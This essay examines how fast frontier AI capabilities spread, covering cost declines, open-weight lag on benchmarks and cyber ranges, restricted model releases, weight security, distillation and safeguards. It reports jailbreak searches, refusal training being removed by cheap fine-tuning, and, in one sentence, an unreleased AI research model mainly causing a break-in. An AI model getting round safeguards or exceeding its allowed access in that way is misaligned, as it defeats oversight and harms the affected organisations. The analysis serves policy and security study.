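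The 13-fold figure measures the price of using a model, so it should not go into the training formula. Prices can also fall because companies accept lower profits or larger losses. Gundlach and co-authors, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), tried to remove these effects. They found that the price of a given benchmark score was falling 5-fold to 10-fold a year. They then looked only at open-weight models, which competing companies can host, and divided out the falling price of hardware. The remaining fall, which they attributed to better algorithms, was about 3-fold a year.

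This matches the older estimate for pre-training. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares both with Dario Amodei's guess of about 4-fold a year and notes that all three agree closely. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because one figure is for the compute used in pre-training and another is for the cost of running a finished model, and there is no strong reason for those to fall at the same rate.

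Other ways of measuring prices give very different results. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models and found that, at constant quality, prices only about halved each year. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use was growing faster than token prices were falling. Zhu's result also depends a good deal on how quality is measured. Excluding benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate of 0.73 log points by 0.49.

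Much of the gap between Zhu's and Epoch AI's estimates probably arises because Zhu follows prices across the market, while Roodman and Bye look for the cheapest model that can do the job. Somebody with a fixed harmful task can choose the cheapest model, so Roodman and Bye's figure is more relevant to dissemination. Zhu's is more relevant to long, open-ended work, in which a model may need many attempts.

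For many harmful tasks, the price of using a model may never have been much of an obstacle, which is Scher's reason for ignoring it. A group that can spend thousands of dollars will not be deterred by the $24 cost of an exploit, so whether the model can do the task at all matters more. His critic replied that costs do become significant for the hardest tasks a model can manage. If so, falling prices would mostly help attackers who need long runs or many attempts, such as those searching large amounts of code for a new flaw.

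### Do better algorithms need more chips?

If the best new methods work only in very large training runs, a small group cannot use them to save money, and the formula will overestimate how fast its costs fall. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of the transformer with its predecessor, described above, is some evidence that they do. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues looked at a wider set of innovations in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). They call an innovation compute-independent if it gives a similar benefit in small and large training runs, and compute-dependent if it gives a large benefit in large runs but does little in small ones, or even makes the model worse.

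They measure the benefit as a compute-equivalent gain, which is the compute the old method needs to reach some level of performance divided by the compute the new one needs. For the transformer, they used results from the 2017 paper that introduced it. The best earlier system for translating English into French had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a basic transformer did as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of more than 20. Another comparison in the same paper gave a gain of about 50. They class the transformer as compute-dependent, along with mixture-of-experts designs, which use only a few parts of a large network for each token and gave a gain of about 7.

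Sanderson and colleagues then trained small versions of GPT-2 at two sizes, with and without several of these innovations. Three compute-independent innovations together gave a gain of up to 3.5. These were layer normalisation, which keeps the signals inside the network at a stable scale, rotary embeddings, which encode the order of words, and FlashAttention, which makes better use of a chip's memory. The compute-dependent innovations made the smaller model worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger one.

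In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, one of the co-authors, estimates that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99% of the total gain over the years. The paper's experiments do not establish so strong a claim. The larger of the main test models had only about 165 million parameters, and the team never saw a compute-dependent innovation produce the large benefit it is supposed to have. They did see such innovations stop hurting performance as the model grew, which fits the theory, but the classification of innovations as compute-dependent rests mostly on earlier papers. The team also kept the training data fixed and left out post-training, where much of the recent progress seems to have happened.

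Suppose they are right anyway. Gundlach and colleagues note that the compute budgets of notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. If a few old inventions save more compute in larger runs, this growth alone will look like steady algorithmic progress, even if nobody is inventing anything. A follower aiming at a fixed capability doesn't benefit from that growth. It saves compute once, when it switches to the better method, and other people's larger training runs don't further reduce the compute it needs.

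If scale dependence were the full explanation, the cost of a fixed capability would soon fall only as hardware got cheaper. But in Scher's data it fell steeply from 2023 to 2025, years after the transformer had become standard. Something else must have lowered it, most likely a mixture of better data, post-training and help from stronger models. Scale dependence is therefore a good reason to distrust estimates based on the frontier's history, but a weaker reason to think that followers' costs will stop falling.

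What counts as a large training run also changes. Researchers demonstrated the transformer's value in runs of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, each of which a single modern data-centre GPU can complete in less than a day. As hardware improves, smaller groups can use methods that once required a major laboratory.

### If frontier-scale experiments stopped

Finding an algorithmic innovation may take more compute than using it. If so, ending the largest experiments would slow the fall in cost for everyone, including developers who copy innovations from others. As Epoch AI has pointed out, spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms were improving, so nobody has seen what happens to algorithmic progress when compute stays flat.

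Josephson thinks progress would slow, because researchers cannot recognise many of the most valuable ideas without large experiments. His example is multi-query attention, a technique that saves memory. It did not look especially useful when it appeared in 2019, because researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not scarce. It became important as models grew. Conversely, Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

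Tom Davidson, who studies the effects of automating AI research, objects that people can extrapolate from smaller experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few training runs are at the frontier. Josephson accepts the point but replies that even a minor experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of top-end chips. If so, discovery still needs a lot of compute, but it may not need frontier-scale training, so a ban on only the largest runs would let much of the research continue.

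Work on data and post-training might be affected even less. Ho observes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Followers would also have existing methods they had not yet adopted. A stop would probably slow algorithmic progress without ending it. If the yearly gain dropped from 10-fold to 3-fold, the wait for the $1 million model would grow from 2.6 years to 4.8 years. This is why Barnett's proposed halt would limit research as well as training.

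### If AI does the research

AI could instead make the cost fall faster. Most algorithmic progress comes from ordinary research and engineering, which Scher and Thiergart note may be among the earlier kinds of work that AI can automate. Better software would then make the AI systems doing this work more capable, or let the same chips run more of them, and they would improve the software further.

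Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on the returns to research. Suppose that doubling the total research effort to date multiplies software efficiency by 2ʳ. If *r* is greater than 1, each doubling of effort more than doubles efficiency, so the same chips can do more than twice as much research and the next doubling comes sooner. If *r* is less than 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. According to Ho, published estimates of *r* are very uncertain and lie on both sides of 1.

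Ho thinks those estimates contain two opposing errors. They assume that software has been improving 3-fold a year, so they understate what researchers have achieved if the true figure is nearer 10-fold. But they also attribute to researchers gains that may have come from larger training runs, which a million AI researchers could not reproduce without the chips. Ho leans towards thinking that a lack of chips will prevent an explosive speed-up, though he says that the evidence is shaky and that better data might offer a way around the shortage.

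There may also be limits on how much research can happen at once. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress could depend on how well they can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. If one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, extra researchers do not help much.

AI is already helping with this work. Jaeho Lee and Thomas Kwa, also writing for Epoch AI, looked at contributions to the code of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The share of working days on which contributors merged code that would have taken very high effort rose from about 2% to about 8% in the year to mid-2026. In October 2026, David Owen and Lynette Bye concluded for Epoch AI that AI could not yet automate AI research, but would claim that it could. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE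 tasks* puts the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, up from about 15%.

Automating AI research could make costs fall much faster. Ho thinks there is about a 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in a single year once AI research is automated. At that rate, the $1 billion model would cost $1 million after seven months. Other developers' costs would fall as quickly only if they learned the leader's new methods, or if they had their own automated researchers and enough chips to run them.

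## How soon others match a new capability

Once a well-funded developer matches a $1 billion model and publishes the weights, a small group can use the published model without waiting two or three years for the training cost to fall to $1 million. On most of the recent tests, the best open-weight models have been three to eight months behind the best closed models, whose developers don't publish the weights. Most of these open models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

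The lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability and the first widely available model to match it. Researchers usually estimate it by looking backwards. They take an open-weight model's score on a test and find the earliest closed model that did at least as well. Let *F*(*t*) be the highest score of any closed model released by date *t*. If an open-weight model released on date *T* scores *s*, its lag is

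*L* = *T* − min{*t* : *F*(*t*) ≥ *s*}.

This backward-looking lag is the calendar lag described earlier. The forward-looking lag is the time until an open model matches today's best closed model. It matters more to anyone preparing defences, but nobody can measure it until the match happens. The two lags are equal only if the followers advance as fast as the leaders, so a backward-looking lag of six months doesn't mean that today's best closed model will have an open equivalent six months from now.

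### What counts as a match

Test scores contain error, so researchers have to decide how close two scores must be to count as a match. Epoch AI's main measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, across every level of the index that open models had reached since January 2023. An open model counted as having caught up if the difference in scores was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V2, for example, counted as matching GPT-4 after about 14 months, although it scored one point lower. The delay also varied widely over the period. In the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

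In May 2026 Epoch AI measured the lag again with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. They resampled the benchmark scores and counted the two models as matched if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. Open models lagged by four months on average.

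This rule is generous to open models, since an open model can pass even if it is probably worse than the closed one. When the researchers required the open model's best estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points would take nearly seven months. Six months is therefore probably closer to what most people would mean by catching up. The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap grew, because the method changed and four months is well inside the earlier interval.

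### Public tests and private ones

A US government testing centre, CAISI (2026), got a longer lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026. Its method treats models as students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty δ, and the probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI fitted these values to results from 16 benchmarks and 35 models, then compared V4 Pro's ability with the American frontier over time.

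V4 Pro looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report. On CAISI's own suite, which was chosen in advance and included non-public tests, it looked more like GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro nearly matched Opus 4.6 on GPQA Diamond, a public science test, scoring 90% to Opus's 91%. It trailed by more, 44% to 60%, on PortBench, a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language. CAISI ran V4 Pro on servers it had set up itself and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the weaker results on CAISI's suite.

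Another comparison, which covered 17 benchmarks, had a similar result. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Some developers probably tune their models to well-known tests, or fail to remove the questions from their training data. Epoch AI says such tuning is one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

Old tests also make the gap look smaller. V4 Pro scored at least 96% on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, which left GPT-5.5 almost no room to score higher. For a similar reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* against judging models from different years by a single set of benchmarks.

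Jamie Dborin, founder of the AI company Doubleword, showed how misleading one measure can be. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, June 2026) plotted the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which Scher also used. The lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. But when Dborin did the same for 18 separate benchmarks, their average lag was flat at just under five months for the whole period.

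As of 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

### Short hacking tasks and long ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones at cyberattack in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), using two kinds of test. The first is a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, ranging from technical novice to expert level. Each model had five attempts at each task. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as a closed model from five months earlier.

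The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than a closed model from seven months earlier that had not been at the frontier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than narrow tasks. It also could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or lost track of a long plan.

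These results gave a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The open models were also cheaper. A full-length run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag on these tests may be slightly shorter.

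In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of six to seven months earlier. That need not mean the gap had grown again since July. The underlying index combines about fifteen benchmarks which, according to Epoch AI, mostly test whether a model can build an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Open models are weaker at this than at finding flaws. In results reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding vulnerabilities, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, which tests building exploits, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%.

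A model can be months behind the frontier and still be dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

None of these studies measures the lag for help with biological weapons, and AISI cautions against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. The nearest evidence, from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), concerns willingness to help. GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct.

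### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the model's weights, or parameters, by 27 July. K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it by far the largest open-weight model yet. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten the best American models at front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Across the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

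In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculated the lag in several ways. Closed models are released weeks or months apart, so K3's score usually falls between the scores of two of them. The lag is shorter when measured from the release of the model that scored just above K3 than from the release of the one that scored just below.

| Measure | Closed model just above K3 | Closed model just below K3 | Lag |
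|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 37 to 49 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | 133 to 161 days |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | GPT-5.2 Pro or an older model | not given | at least 217 days |

Depending on the test, K3 was about six weeks, five months or more than seven months behind. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 does well at both. The ECI is the better guide to general ability because it accounts for how hard each benchmark is. But K3's ECI score was preliminary, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. On Epoch AI's May scores, that could put K3 level with anything from GPT-5.2, then seven months old, to GPT-5.5, then less than three months old.

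None of Moonshot's 35 benchmarks covered cyberattack, biology or chemistry. The British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, filled part of that gap a week after the launch. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on ExploitBench, whose 41 tasks involve real flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. K3 never achieved it, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

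On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. The network has no active defenders, so attacking it is much easier than breaking into a well-protected company. Still, the testers concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own once someone had given it access.

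### Models that the laboratories hold back

All of these lags start from the day a closed model was released or announced, but the capability exists earlier. Anthropic's staff could use a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, which scaling01 estimates to be about as capable, only in June.

This makes a large difference to K3's lag. The first closed model to score above K3 on the Artificial Analysis index was Fable 5, which had been out for 37 days. If Mythos Preview would also have scored above K3, as seems likely, the lag is 142 days counting from when Anthropic's staff first had it. This is probably an upper estimate for that pair of models, because the February version may differ from the one announced in April. Other companies may have had even better unreleased models.

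Holding models back can also make followers appear to catch up when they have not. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) noted that some American laboratories were slowing releases because of security risks while Chinese ones pressed ahead. scaling01 thinks this mostly explains why K3 looked so close. Chinese laboratories can also hold models back, however. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, and a model is of no use to a terrorist until its developer publishes it.

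The forecast lag may also be longer. scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' ECI scores and found that they would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. This forecast used an estimated score of 161 for Mythos Preview, converted from Anthropic's own version of the index. Separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai gave lags of just under nine months. The predicted dates may already be too late. Raschka's figure for December shows Kimi K3.1 Pro level with closed models from around the start of September, well after Mythos Preview, though confirming this would require an ECI score for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

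For the general abilities these indexes measure, a reasonable estimate of the lag behind the best public model is four to eight months. Developers also use their models privately before releasing them, which adds a month or more. The lag is shorter for popular kinds of coding and probably longer for attacks that require many steps.

### From the data centre to the gaming card

Although K3's weights are public, a group that wants to use the model has to buy or rent a small cluster, or use a company that hosts it. Even compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about 44 times the memory of the best gaming card.

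A second lag therefore passes before a capability runs on consumer hardware. Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months, mentioned earlier, starts from the frontier model's release, so it should not be added to the first lag. In one Epoch AI comparison, models of up to 40 billion parameters, small enough for a single RTX 5090 card, were about seven months behind. The estimate may be off, because small models are especially likely to be tuned to benchmarks and because it dates from August 2025, before models like K3. The second lag hardly matters to a group with money, which can easily rent chips. It matters more for detecting misuse, because a hosting company may notice misuse on the chips it rents out.

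In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) examined more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed for a modest average score on six benchmarks had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri then broke past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured the computing power needed to generate them with models under 30 billion parameters. Nearly all of the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100s, an old data-centre chip that sells second-hand, would be enough for any of them and would cost some thousands of dollars in total.

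This shows that the computing power is cheap, but Puri assumed that models of this size could do the work well enough. Some evidence supports that assumption. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters was more politically persuasive than a human control group, and the original DeepNude app, which made fake nude pictures of real women, used a small image model. Ordinary business uses of AI, such as transcribing phone calls, took more computing power than the harmful campaigns did, so a limit on chips strict enough to stop the campaigns would also stop those business uses.

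These are serious crimes, but the main argument is about mass deaths. Puri's results support the claim that capabilities spread to almost anyone once they become cheap, but they provide little evidence about whether a model running on a gaming graphics card could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

### Is the gap in AI research growing?

A growing gap in the ability to do AI research would matter more than most other gaps, because the leaders' models would help them pull further ahead. Some results suggest that this gap is growing. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% in CAISI's tests, no better than V4 Pro two months earlier, while the best closed scores had risen from 60% for Opus 4.6 in February to about 80% for Mythos Preview in April. PortBench tests only the rewriting of software, but a large part of AI research is engineering. In scaling01's trends, Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI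 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 16 for Z.ai and 14 for Moonshot.

After testing V4 Pro, CAISI wrote only that the American frontier tends to lead by roughly eight months. The press somewhat overstated this result. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* presented the test as evidence that Chinese models were losing ground. CAISI's next assessment put GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which was then six months old.

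Tests closer to AI research suggest the opposite. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 led every model, open or closed, on PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI agent can improve another model through post-training. K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up experiments. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. That length was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about 11 months. However, Mozilla campaigns for open AI, and short trends like these can change with the next release.

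On the public evidence, the gap in research ability does not seem to be growing consistently. But the closed models that matter most for research are those the laboratories use internally, and outsiders mostly cannot test them until months later. The laboratories' lead could therefore grow for some time before these measurements showed it.

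## Keeping models and methods in few hands

Leading developers keep followers from catching up even sooner by restricting who may use their best models, guarding the weights against theft, trying to stop rivals from training on the models' answers, and keeping much of their research secret. A developer that does publish weights can first train the model to refuse dangerous requests. All these measures slow the spread of AI capabilities, but some mainly slow terrorists and others mainly slow commercial rivals.

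### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can choose its customers. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix such flaws before other developers had models that could find them. It committed up to $100 million in free use of the model.

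By early June the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic added about 150 organisations and forecast that many other AI companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI already had one. On 30 April AISI reported that GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. No model before Mythos Preview had completed it, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Willison (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was on general sale. Within 23 days of Anthropic's announcement, anyone could therefore buy a model with similar hacking ability, though with OpenAI's safeguards.

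Epoch AI put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend on its index of cyber benchmarks, but its lead over the nearest rival was only a few weeks. The restriction still kept some capability scarce. When AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, it completed the network "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to complete a second network, "Cooling Tower". GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, an open-weight model, completed it in 1 of 10, and Moonshot published K3's weights 111 days after the Mythos announcement.

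Restricted access is also hard to enforce. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a small group of outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day it was announced, partly through a contractor. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the article, thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. The group could use the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut them off. But Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will need tools of this kind for defence, and each one given access makes a leak more likely.

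In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Separate AI systems called classifiers detect requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Approved security teams get Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the hacking restrictions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request, and found none. AISI did make progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic expects someone to find one eventually, and hopes to make misuse slow and expensive enough to catch.

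The strict form of the restriction thus lasted two months. It did little to delay OpenAI, and is most useful against criminals and terrorists, who cannot build such a model and have to use someone else's.

### Guarding the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer monitoring its use. Developers try to prevent theft by encrypting the weights, giving few employees access to them and limiting how fast data can leave the servers that hold them. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to leave at one gigabit per second, but about three months at one megabit per second, which gives the developer time to notice. Such a limit is practical because a model's answers are mostly text and take up little bandwidth. However, a busy service needs a looser limit, and limiting transfer speeds doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

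These precautions are probably good enough to stop most criminals. Hendrycks and his co-authors doubt that they would stop a superpower's spies, and everyday security at AI companies has not been reassuring. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the public first learned of Mythos because Anthropic had left details of it in an open database. A company's own AI agents could also cause trouble. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* recounts that OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that a research model it had never released was mainly responsible. In both cases, a developer lost control of something it meant to keep inside the company, though no weights were stolen.

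How long weight security delays a group depends on the group's other ways to get the same capability. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* models each route as having a constant yearly rate of success and adds the rates of independent routes. Suppose a group would wait an average of two years to obtain a stolen copy (a rate of 0.5 a year) and six months to find an equivalent open-weight model (a rate of 2 a year). With both routes open, the rate is 2.5 a year and the average wait is 4.8 months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen that wait only to six months, while stopping open release but leaving theft possible would lengthen it to two years.

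These rates are invented, but the recent lag of four to eight months suggests that the second is roughly right. Better weight security therefore does little against a terrorist group while other developers keep publishing comparable models. It matters much more for a model that nobody else is about to match, and against a state that wants the newest model immediately. Even after a successful theft, the thief falls behind again unless it can improve the model or steal the next one.

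### How distillation works

In distillation, the follower collects a large set of questions and tasks, sends them to the stronger model (the teacher) and saves the answers. It usually throws out the wrong or badly written ones. It then trains its own model (the student) on what is left. If *x* is a question and *y*₁, *y*₂, … are the successive tokens of the teacher's answer, training adjusts the student's weights θ to reduce

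−Σ log *p*_θ(*y*ₜ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁),

where *p*_θ is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote.

Distillation takes relatively little compute because the teacher model has already found the solutions. A model that learns a hard task by trial and error may fail thousands of times before it gets something right, whereas a student model gets a working solution from its teacher at once. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a July 2026 post that distillation lets Chinese companies build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow. He thinks it can bring them to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.

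The teacher can demonstrate only what it can already do, which ties the follower's progress to the leader's. In the two-country model described earlier, the follower absorbs a fraction δ of the gap each month. Suppose δ = 0.2, the leader gains 2 points a month on some scale of ability, and the follower gains 1 through its own research. The gap settles at 5 points, because the follower then absorbs 1 more point a month and moves as fast as the leader. If the leader stops, the follower catches up in about three and a half months, then slows to 1 point a month because it has nothing left to absorb.

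If a crackdown halved δ, the gap would double to 10 points, or from two and a half months of the leader's progress to five. The follower would still eventually advance as fast as the leader. It would keep falling further behind only if δ fell to zero, which would not happen in practice because δ also covers published research, departing employees and other leaks.

Developers try to limit distillation by closing suspicious accounts and, in Fable 5's case, by running a classifier that sends suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8. These methods work best against operations that make huge numbers of requests, but a follower that needs only a thousand good examples looks much like an ordinary customer. Once anyone has published a capable model, others can distil from it freely. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 together with six smaller models it had already distilled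 from R1.

Distillation may also transfer some abilities better than others. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this might explain why K3 is so much weaker at building exploits than at general coding. This is plausible because closed models refuse most customers' requests for exploits, so a developer distilling from them would have few examples to copy. If so, safeguards on closed models also slow the spread of dangerous skills to models trained on their outputs. But Moonshot may have put less effort into training K3 to hack, and the public evidence is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

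### Secret methods, and what happened to cryptography

Leading developers publish much less about their methods than they once did. Secrecy hinders followers who would otherwise copy a technique from a paper, but it works less well once people can see what the technique achieves. It ends once any other group works out the technique and publishes it. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later and then published its method.

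Governments have tried to keep powerful mathematics secret before. For about thirty years after the Second World War, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its allies had a near-monopoly on advanced cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. Serious work needed special machines or mainframe computers costing millions of dollars, and few people outside government had either. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, found a way for two people to exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. GCHQ kept the method secret, but four years later, in 1977, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology independently found essentially the same method, which became known as RSA, and published it.

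The heavy computation RSA required delayed its spread for longer. Personal computers could not run it comfortably until around 1990. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that used RSA to encrypt email, and copies soon spread worldwide over the internet. American export law treated strong encryption as a munition, and federal investigators pursued Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case without charges. Software companies, which had more to lose, obeyed the rules and sold weaker versions abroad. Many of these used 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1997 a Berkeley graduate student found one in three and a half hours using a network of ordinary workstations. The government lifted most of the controls in 2000.

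The controls therefore worked for some time against law-abiding companies and their customers, but were much less effective against foreign intelligence services, which had their own mathematicians, or anyone willing to download PGP. Several features of that history recur with AI: independent groups rediscovered the secret, falling hardware costs made it affordable for everyone, and a single publisher was enough to end the monopoly.

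Encryption also differs from frontier AI in two large ways. Encryption mostly protects people, so the failure of the controls made the world's computers safer. If the secret had been an easy way to break every code, the same failure would have been a disaster. The RSA method also fits on a page, whereas training a frontier model takes a huge cluster of chips, which governments can find.

The greatest difference is that a developer can switch off a model it hosts. On 12 June 2026 the US government used its export-control powers to forbid any foreign national to use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, and announced the same day that it was doing so. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government had learned of a possible jailbreak, but the flaws found with it were minor and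 other public models could find them too. The government relaxed the controls at the end of the month, as Bove reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). If Anthropic's account is right, legitimate users lost access for more than two weeks and attackers lost nothing. The order did show that a hosted model can be recalled, unlike PGP or Kimi K3.

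### Safeguards in models that anyone can download

A hosted model's strongest protections, such as classifiers, monitoring and bans, are outside the model, so a copy of its weights does not include them. The copy does keep the effects of refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests.

This training is weak protection against anyone who tries to remove it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites experiments in which a small amount of further training undid it within minutes and at trivial cost. Gomes adds that the same attack has worked on closed models whose developers let customers fine-tune them, so closing the weights does not solve the problem by itself. But a host can at least inspect what its customers are training. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests on open-weight models.

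Licences offer even weaker protection. Meta forbade military use of its open models, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used them anyway, according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025). The paper also warns that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it for a harmless purpose.

A more promising approach is to publish a model that never had the dangerous ability. The developer can leave the relevant material out of the training data, or train the model in separable parts and withhold the dangerous one. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training of this general kind. A determined user could still try to teach the model what is missing, but that takes suitable data and expertise, which a novice lacks. The approach seems better suited to biology, where most of the danger comes from a fairly distinct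 body of knowledge, than to hacking, which is hard to separate from programming.

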